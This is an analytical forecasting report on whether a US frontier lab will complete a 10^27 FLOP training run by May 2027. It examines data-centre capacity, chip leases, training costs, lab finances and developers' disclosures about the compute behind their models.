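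Problems with supplies and finance can also delay a site. SpaceX's third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists whether the company can "obtain sufficient power, GPUs, other critical components" among the uncertainties in its plans. (GPUs are the processors, such as the H100, that do most AI training.) Anthropic has warned its future shareholders that some suppliers depend on borrowed money, and that capacity it has contracted for may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $214 billion of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or on contracts that someone could still terminate.

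Companies have changed their plans too. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*). Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, will not be complete until the end of 2028. Construction on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin paused in January 2025. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

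Epoch's mid-2026 projections are now old enough to check against what happened:

- New Carlisle was due to reach 820,000 H100-equivalents in June. Epoch recorded that level in October, four months late.
- Meta's Prometheus was due to reach a million at the start of October. Epoch still had it at 770,000 at the end of November.
- The Cedar Rapids site was due to open with almost a million in mid-November. It was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month.
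- Abilene reached its projected size on the projected date, if Epoch is right about the last two buildings.

Colossus 2 did better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected 1.4 million for it in 2026, and the site passed that by the end of November. Still, delays of several months are common enough that forecasts should assume one.

But a delay only matters if a lab needs the delayed building. Even if no new AI data centre opened anywhere between December 2026 and the deadline, every site in the table except the last could still do the run in about two months or less if a lab used the whole site for it. The commitments that Anthropic might lose are also mostly for later years. Of the $69.8 billion it expects to pay in the year to September 2027, only about $4.3 billion is conditional or could be terminated.

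New construction can't help much by the deadline either. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes that fitting out a building, installing racks and connecting the network takes 150 days after the roof is finished. A building roofed on 1 January 2027 would therefore start work on 31 May, the last day a qualifying model can be released. Epoch also expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants the company to have closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, but that is seven months after the deadline.

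### Who else uses the chips

A site's total capacity overstates what one training run can use. Labs also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a large site may have several tenants. Even a single tenant may run its buildings as separate clusters. Colossus 2 arrived in stages: a cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. One of the smaller clusters, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s, would take 105 days to reach 10^27 FLOP in BF16, or 53 days in FP8. A lab could therefore complete the run without joining clusters together if it could reserve one for that long.

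It is less clear that SpaceXAI can. SpaceX said in its May 2026 prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and that it had leased capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

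The lease has since grown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings:

| | June 2026, SpaceX's final prospectus | October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Term | to May 2029 | into 2029 |
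| Earliest notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

In June the lease covered about 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic had already announced that it was taking all of the older Colossus, which has over 220,000, so about 105,000 were at Colossus 2. Neither company's filing gives a chip count for the October terms, but the prices allow a rough estimate. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,800 per GPU per month. Google has also leased capacity from SpaceX. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash Of GPUs*, it pays $920 million a month for the equivalent of 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 each. Anthropic's extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 more GPUs at Google's price, or 480,000 at the June price.

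If all the extra chips are at Colossus 2, Anthropic will have between just over half and nearly all of the site's roughly 580,000 GPUs. The top of that range can't be right, because other companies use the site too. SpaceXAI trains there, as does Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX has agreed to buy, and the start-up Reflection rents GB300s there for $150 million a month. At Google's price, and assuming Google's chips are also at Colossus 2, the outside tenants would leave SpaceXAI about 130,000 GPUs. That is about 330,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^27 FLOP in three months. The estimate is uncertain, since newer chips probably cost more and some of the leased capacity may be elsewhere, but it suggests that SpaceXAI has kept enough for one large run and not much more.

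SpaceXAI is unlikely to get the leased chips back in time for a run that has to end before June 2027. SpaceX told its regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. But even if either company gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement won't end until early April 2027 and the second until the end of May.

On the other hand, SpaceXAI had Colossus 2 to itself for more than six months. Epoch counts 278,000 H100-equivalents operating there from 19 October 2025 and 556,000 from 6 April 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, those chips could have done about 2.2 × 10^27 operations by 6 May, when Anthropic announced its deal. Grok 5 could have passed 10^27 FLOP before Anthropic, the first outside tenant, arrived if SpaceXAI gave it about half of the site, but nobody outside the company knows what share it got.

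A large enough run by any American frontier lab would also count, including one by Anthropic on chips rented from SpaceXAI. Even if its leases end on their earliest exit dates, Anthropic will keep most of its leased capacity until at least April, so a run that began in December could finish on it. But Anthropic may not use the capacity for training. According to its prospectus, it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand", which suggests the compute is for serving customers, and it plans to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it arrives.

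Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of Abilene and expects the site to host OpenAI's largest cluster. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its data centres, though this figure probably predates the later buildings at Abilene. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have used 17 per cent of that capacity. Anthropic had much less at the end of 2025, so the same run would have displaced much more of its other work.

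A 10^27 FLOP run would take chips away from a lab's customers and researchers, but having to share chips doesn't make the run impossible. Sharing could prevent it if customers and researchers needed nearly every chip the lab had, though even then managers could decide to make them wait.

### Training across several sites

A lab that can't free up one large site could combine several smaller ones. In ordinary pretraining, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text, then all the groups pool their updates to the model before starting the next batch. This exchange is quick inside one building, but connections between cities carry less data and have longer delays, so chips spend more time waiting and utilisation falls. A lab can reduce the waiting by having sites exchange updates less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation.

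Epoch describes clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon, though developers have shown that they work below frontier scale. Google is the furthest along, and linking sites is a way for it to get the capacity its rivals have on a single campus. When Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues ranked the largest single clusters in September 2025, they set Google aside as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Data Center Richness, in *Data Centers 2026*, singled out two groups of Google campuses, one around Omaha and Council Bluffs and the other around Columbus, Ohio. In Epoch's mid-2026 series, the Omaha, Council Bluffs and Papillion sites together had about 380,000 H100-equivalents, and Columbus and New Albany had 430,000. The Columbus group could do 10^27 FLOP in 68 days, compared with 94 days at Pryor alone.

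The other labs would gain less from linking sites. If OpenAI could use all of both Fairwater sites and link them without losing efficiency, the run would take 24 days instead of 38 at Atlanta alone. Saving two weeks would hardly justify the engineering work for a run of 10^27 FLOP, though linking would be easier to justify for a run of 10^28 FLOP. Linking also adds no spare chips, and OpenAI would have to free capacity at both sites at the same time.

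Anthropic would find it particularly hard to combine sites in one training run, because it uses four families of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and describes software that Anthropic built over several years to assign workloads to chips. Sending each job to a suitable site is much easier than running one job across all of them. But Anthropic has little need to combine sites for a run of 10^27 FLOP. In addition to New Carlisle and the SpaceX lease, it has Lake Mariner in New York State, for which Epoch raised its figure to 293,000 H100-equivalents of Google chips on 31 October. Lake Mariner alone could do the run in 100 days.

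Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across sites. Copies of the model can generate attempts at tasks in different places, sending back results and collecting updated parameters from time to time, so slow connections matter less. A lab can also pretrain a model at one site and move it to another for reinforcement learning. Both stages count towards the total, so no single site needs enough free chips to do most of the work.

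## What money and competition push the labs to do

Any of the frontier labs can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At current prices, it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic what each already spends on computing in ten days to a month. It is less clear that a lab would choose to do such a run, because it could use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train several smaller models.

### The price of one run

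A 10^27 FLOP training run in BF16 takes 29 million H100-days, or about 700 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.4 billion, or half as much in FP8.

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the cost of a one-year rental at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. Epoch's median estimate for Anthropic in 2024 is $1.95, because the company signed long contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

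As a check, Anthropic paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under the June lease terms for chips equivalent to roughly 570,000 H100s, or about $3 per H100-hour. Google's SpaceX lease, at $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, works out at about $4.50 per H100-hour if the GPUs are GB200s.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Cost in BF16 | Cost in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Typical of 2024 | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
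| $2.60 | 30 per cent higher | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $3.00 | Anthropic's lease, June terms | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $4.50 | Google's lease | $3.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

These costs assume 40 per cent utilisation, which is too high for reinforcement learning (RL). If half the operations came from RL at 12.5 per cent utilisation, the middle of Epoch's range, the BF16 run would cost about $2.9 billion at $2 an hour. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI use many chips that they or their parent companies own, so they avoid paying another company's profit margin.

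### What the labs already spend

Anthropic's spending shows how quickly a run of this size has become affordable. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. At $2 an hour, a 10^27 FLOP run would have cost more than three times the 2023 bill, over half of the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024, and a fifth of the $6.8 billion it spent in 2025. It would cost 3.5 per cent of a year's spending at the latest rate of almost $40 billion a year.

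OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. A 10^27 FLOP training run would take 3 per cent of that at $2 per GPU-hour and 6 per cent at the price Google pays SpaceX.

Google and Meta buy most of the chips they use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the planned capital spending of the largest cloud and internet companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, though part of that goes to leases and power contracts for later years. Epoch estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Meta 2.3 million.

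### How competition could lead to a larger run

The argument that competition will produce a 10^27 FLOP model rests on four claims. Customers pay for the best model and buy less from a lab that falls behind. Rivals catch up within months, so a lab has to keep improving. The lab has already contracted for the chips, so a large run adds little to its bills. Investors value a lab highly if they expect it to lead. A lab that holds back while its rivals train larger models would therefore risk both its revenue and its share price.

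Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is some evidence for the first step. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent over the previous quarter, down from 144 per cent the quarter before (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to model quality, saying that users had disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Mowshowitz also mentions worries about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data, and claims that demand dips in the summer. Customers can cut back quickly because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the tokens they use, with a smaller part from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

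But they didn't leave in large numbers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which means its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A few months of weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth rather than reduced its existing business.

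In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of cyber capabilities. This is the best recent measurement of how fast others catch up. The leading labs also overtake one another in sales. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July.

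A short lead gives a lab less time to earn back the cost of a large run, but at these revenues it doesn't need long. If a better model raised Anthropic's revenue 10 per cent above its third-quarter level for six months, it would bring in an extra $3.4 billion before the cost of serving the new customers. That is slightly more than the highest price in the table.

The contracts are the easiest part of this argument to confirm. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments include a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and Anthropic owes the rent whether the chips train a model or sit idle. A large run therefore mostly takes chips away from other work rather than adding to the lab's spending. The fixed rent makes such a run easier to justify to a finance department, but it does the same for every other use of the chips.

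The evidence is mixed on whether investors push labs to spend more on compute. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least five times its third-quarter rate. A lab with second-rate models would struggle to earn that much. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, reports that OpenAI has used its larger computing capacity as a selling point. Yet in April Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. Investors seem to reward revenue and to tolerate large compute bills when they expect revenue to follow.

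### How the labs have reacted to one another

Anthropic's approach to compute spending changed a good deal within a year. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February 2026 he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others. In April the company signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added a third supplier, CoreWeave. The lease from SpaceX followed in May. By November, You's figures put the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI.

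Meta had made a similar turn in late 2025. It had fallen behind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired top researchers at very high salaries and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

These reactions were changes in spending and hiring, not decisions to train a larger model because a rival had done so. Anthropic was also responding at least as much to customer demand as to a rival's model. The competition argument shows that labs badly want better models, but it supports a forecast of 10^27 FLOP only if a larger run is the best way to get one.

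### How much computing each lab has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing capacity five labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined. The last column shows how much of that capacity a 100-day BF16 run would have taken.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share for a 100-day run |
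|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 19% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 25% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 29% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 48% |

Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips OpenAI has is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server draws. Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got almost the same answer, 1.64 million chips.

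The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch started with an OpenAI memo to investors that gave Anthropic's capacity as about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the difference. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is that their labs share chips with cloud customers and with the systems that choose ads and posts.

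At the end of 2025, a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken a large part of any lab's capacity for more than three months, which helps explain why no lab is known to have done one by then. This constraint is weaker now. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which it took to imply about 4 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. The same run would then take about 4 per cent of OpenAI's chips and 6 per cent of Anthropic's.

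The labs could also rent more chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that all five labs used less than half. But renting at short notice is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which would have paid for a 10^27 FLOP run even at the highest price in the table of costs.

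### Serving, experiments and final training

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and development, which includes training. Research had received a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models, and found a similar pattern at other labs.

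Anthropic leans further towards research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. That leaves at least $5.9 billion for research and development in six months. A 10^27 FLOP run at $3 per GPU-hour would have taken about a third of that $5.9 billion.

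Anthropic has since published its own estimates of how it divided its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and research done by AI systems used about 12 per cent. Neither figure separates final training from experiments, and a single week could easily miss a large run.

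Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, each of these cost at most $140 million, or 2.4 per cent of Anthropic's research compute bill for the first half of the year. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, which would be more typical of RL, the share would be less than a tenth. Anthropic could have afforded much larger models but in most cases chose to use the compute for something else. This is the best evidence against using a lab's budget to predict the size of its models.

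### Why a lab might prefer the other uses

Serving customers brings in revenue immediately. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 on less than $3 billion of compute for serving, or more than $5 of revenue per dollar of that compute. If it could have sold another $1.4 billion worth of serving compute at that rate, it would have taken in more than $7 billion. This is an upper estimate, because the next customer is probably worth less than the average one, but it is far above the rental price of the chips.

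It also depends on whether customers are waiting, as they were in the spring. Axios reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and in May Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The shortage may have eased since. In November Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve AI agents, models that work through long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Anthropic's slower growth could also leave it with spare chips, because it has to pay for its long-term contracts regardless.

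Larger models are also more expensive to serve. A model trained with ten times the compute is typically about 3.2 times as large, so the same chips would answer fewer than a third as many requests. That is a serious disadvantage when labs compete on price. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million.

Labs have also begun using chips to run AI agents for their own research. Epoch estimated in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers would pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believes this may prefer to use its chips to run experiments with thousands of agents rather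 than to train one very large model.

SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, but its parent company, SpaceX, chose to rent much of its capacity to competitors. Renting out the chip-time for one 10^27 FLOP run in BF16 earns SpaceX between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion, depending on the tenant. SpaceX would have to expect a lot from a larger Grok to give up that income.

These alternatives explain why the known record stopped rising, but they become less of an obstacle as the labs grow. Suppose OpenAI ends 2026 with the equivalent of 7 million H100s and still uses half of them for research. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 8 per cent of that half, so it would fit even if experiments and agents took 90 per cent. Only one of the five labs has to decide that such a run is worthwhile, although their decisions are not independent, because they all face similar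 prices and read the same research.

### Whether the money could run short by May 2027

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares.

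Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay for almost four years of compute at the third-quarter rate with no revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year. Even if growth stopped, a year's revenue at the third-quarter level would be $68 billion, nearly as much as the $69.8 billion due on its compute and other commitments in the year to September 2027.

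Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic will need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to cover what it has promised to spend, and could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. That would be a problem over the next couple of years as a whole, so most of the danger comes after the May 2027 deadline, which is less than six months away.

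OpenAI is more exposed to a loss of funding. It depends on investors because its planned compute spending for 2026 is higher than its annualised revenue was in August. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its compute deals at $750 billion. If OpenAI couldn't raise new funding, it would have to make cuts quickly. But cancelling one training run would save only a few per cent of its annual compute bill, and would save no cash if it had already contracted for the chips.

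A credit squeeze would mostly affect new capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom guaranteed most of a $34.5 billion loan for the chips it supplies. Lenders without the guarantee charged 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027, so trouble in the credit markets could delay some of the later chips but would not remove those already running.

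Google and Meta face a similar problem. The companies leading the construction now put most of their operating profits into capital spending, and Epoch sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing after 2026. A cut announced in early 2027 would reduce what they can train in 2028 but would have little effect on a run that has to end by May 2027.

If financial strain does matter before the deadline, it will probably be by changing how labs divide their chips between research and paying customers. A lab under pressure to show a profit would move chips to customers, and a large training run would be an obvious thing to postpone because it brings in no revenue until the model is released.

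## What developers have said about their training compute

No American developer is known to have announced a training run of 10^27 FLOP. In the most specific recent statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, a tenth of the threshold. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models predict text, but these don't show how much compute the models took. Elon Musk has given parameter counts for Grok 5, but outsiders lack the other numbers needed to convert them into FLOP.

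### Anthropic

McCandlish's claim covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", as Nesov quotes it in backslashN's thread, and McCandlish added that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure also seems to be in Kaplan's article of the same day, from which backslashN quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also credits the figure to Kaplan. A longer account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), credits the figure to McCandlish's post and the explanation of it to Kaplan. Who wrote it first hardly matters for the forecasting question, because both are co-founders and 财联社's newswire report *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) attributed the statement to the company itself.

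McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes RL, which rules out the most obvious omission, but a smaller one may remain. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that labs now spend significant compute on generating synthetic training data and on distillation, which is training on a teacher model's outputs, and that official counts often leave this compute out. If Anthropic trained some of its Opus models partly on the outputs of a much larger model, the Opus totals might not include the compute used to train that larger model.

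McCandlish wrote "most" and could presumably have written "all" if no model had passed 10^26 FLOP, so at least one probably did. Anthropic's base models increase in size from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos, which are both at the top of the range. The company released at least four Fable and Mythos models in 2026, but they were outnumbered by its smaller releases. Nesov concludes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

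The wording doesn't limit how far above 10^26 FLOP the exceptions went, so a Fable model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and one trained with 2 × 10^27 would both fit. The context weakly favours the smaller number. McCandlish's point was that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's training compute, which would be an odd thing to say if the company's best-known models had used more than ten times the figure quoted.

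The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, one of which Kaplan confirmed is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. Any of the three could have taken more compute to train than any model the company sells. The model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January could also take more.

Anthropic had earlier made a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model. In March 2025 Willison (2025) republished a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about the model. The company said that Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The reported cost is consistent with training compute below 10^26 FLOP, since $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP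 in BF16, or twice that in FP8, at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

The two remarks, made 21 months apart, are consistent. A training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would use more than four times the compute of a 2 × 10^25 run, so the model would be "much bigger" by most standards and still under 10^26. But many readers in 2025 would have taken the promise to mean that Anthropic's main models would soon pass 10^26, and most of those models hadn't by the end of 2026. A developer's hint that bigger models are coming is therefore poor evidence for any particular number of FLOP.

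Kaplan says better methods now account for most of the growth in capability, so a run's compute has become a poor guide to how good the model is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If Kaplan is right, Anthropic could compete through May 2027 without coming near the 10^27 threshold. But Anthropic has not said that it will keep its runs below any limit.

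This evidence calls for some caution because McCandlish was arguing for a change in the law. Since June, Anthropic has called for regulators to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and a strong model trained with less than 10^26 supports that proposal. IT之家 reported McCandlish's view that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief also makes Anthropic look good to the investors it is courting. Still, the statement is probably accurate, though limited, because regulators can ask for the real figure and the proposal would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

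If McCandlish is right that a lower threshold would catch more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals', then many of the rivals' models must already be above 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' data, so this is an informed guess at most.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and labs usually keep it secret. Pachocki proposed that labs use it to agree on shared limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing the data despite the real disadvantage to the company, and quoted Pachocki's admission that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

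Loss alone doesn't reveal how much compute a lab used, because loss also falls when the lab improves its data or methods. To estimate compute from OpenAI's loss curve, an outsider would need to know how efficient the company's methods were at each point, which OpenAI keeps secret. The curve is consistent with a 10^27 FLOP model and equally consistent with much smaller runs that used better methods.

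Google's position is less clear. 机器之心 reported that some people responded to Anthropic's charts by calling on Google to publish its own. Meta used to be the most open of the five companies. After its disclosures about Llama 2, it published the compute figure itself in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 4 per cent of the threshold.

A little-noticed technical document could contain a figure for a newer Gemini or Meta model, but it is unlikely to be above 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI regularly looks for such figures and still listed Grok 4 as the record in September, and an announcement of twice Grok 4's compute would have made news.

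### Grok 5

SpaceX, through xAI, has said more about the size of its next model than any other American lab. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk told an investment conference on 14 November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would handle text, images, video and audio. It also reports that on 8 April 2026 he said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5.

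SpaceX's share-sale prospectus is less specific. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) quotes its forecast that the next generation of Grok will scale to "multiple trillions of parameters", with no exact number. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the vague wording may mean that SpaceX hadn't settled on a size in May.

The dates have slipped repeatedly:

- In 2025 Musk said that training on Colossus 2 would begin in September, according to Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*. By Epoch's reckoning, the first chips there started working in mid-October.
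- At the end of 2025, the plan was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. It was still unreleased in early December, more than eight months late.
- On 10 November 2026, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said that Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in another two or three months. That would mean January or February 2027.

The latest promise leaves roughly four months to spare before the deadline, about half of the delay so far.

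Part of the delay may come from software. In December Musk said a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training, RL and serving software from scratch in C and C++. He expects new models to benefit gradually. It is unclear whether April's 6-trillion-parameter run continued on the old software, moved to the new software, or started again. If it started again, the compute from the abandoned attempt would not count towards Grok 5's total.

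In April Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 556,000 H100s. Divided evenly among the seven models in training, that is about 80,000 each, enough to do 10^27 operations in a year in BF16 or six months in FP8. The two largest models presumably got more than an even share, but Musk has not said how much more.

### From parameters to compute

Besides the parameter count, the standard formula requires the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens, and neither is public for Grok 5. The table gives compute estimates for the two announced sizes over a range of active shares and token counts. The estimates assume that the models are mixtures of experts and use Nesov's two ratios of tokens to active parameters, 60 and 120.

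| Share of parameters active | 6 trillion, 60 tokens each | 6 trillion, 120 tokens each | 10 trillion, 60 tokens each | 10 trillion, 120 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| One eighth | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| One quarter | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 |

The results differ by a factor of 90. The active share matters most because, at a fixed token ratio, doubling it also doubles the number of tokens and so quadruples compute.

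These figures exclude RL, which could add a lot of compute. A lab can also use more compute without making the model larger, by training on more tokens than the ratio suggests. Musk said in August that SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data from its 25 years of engineering, but he didn't say how many tokens that would be.

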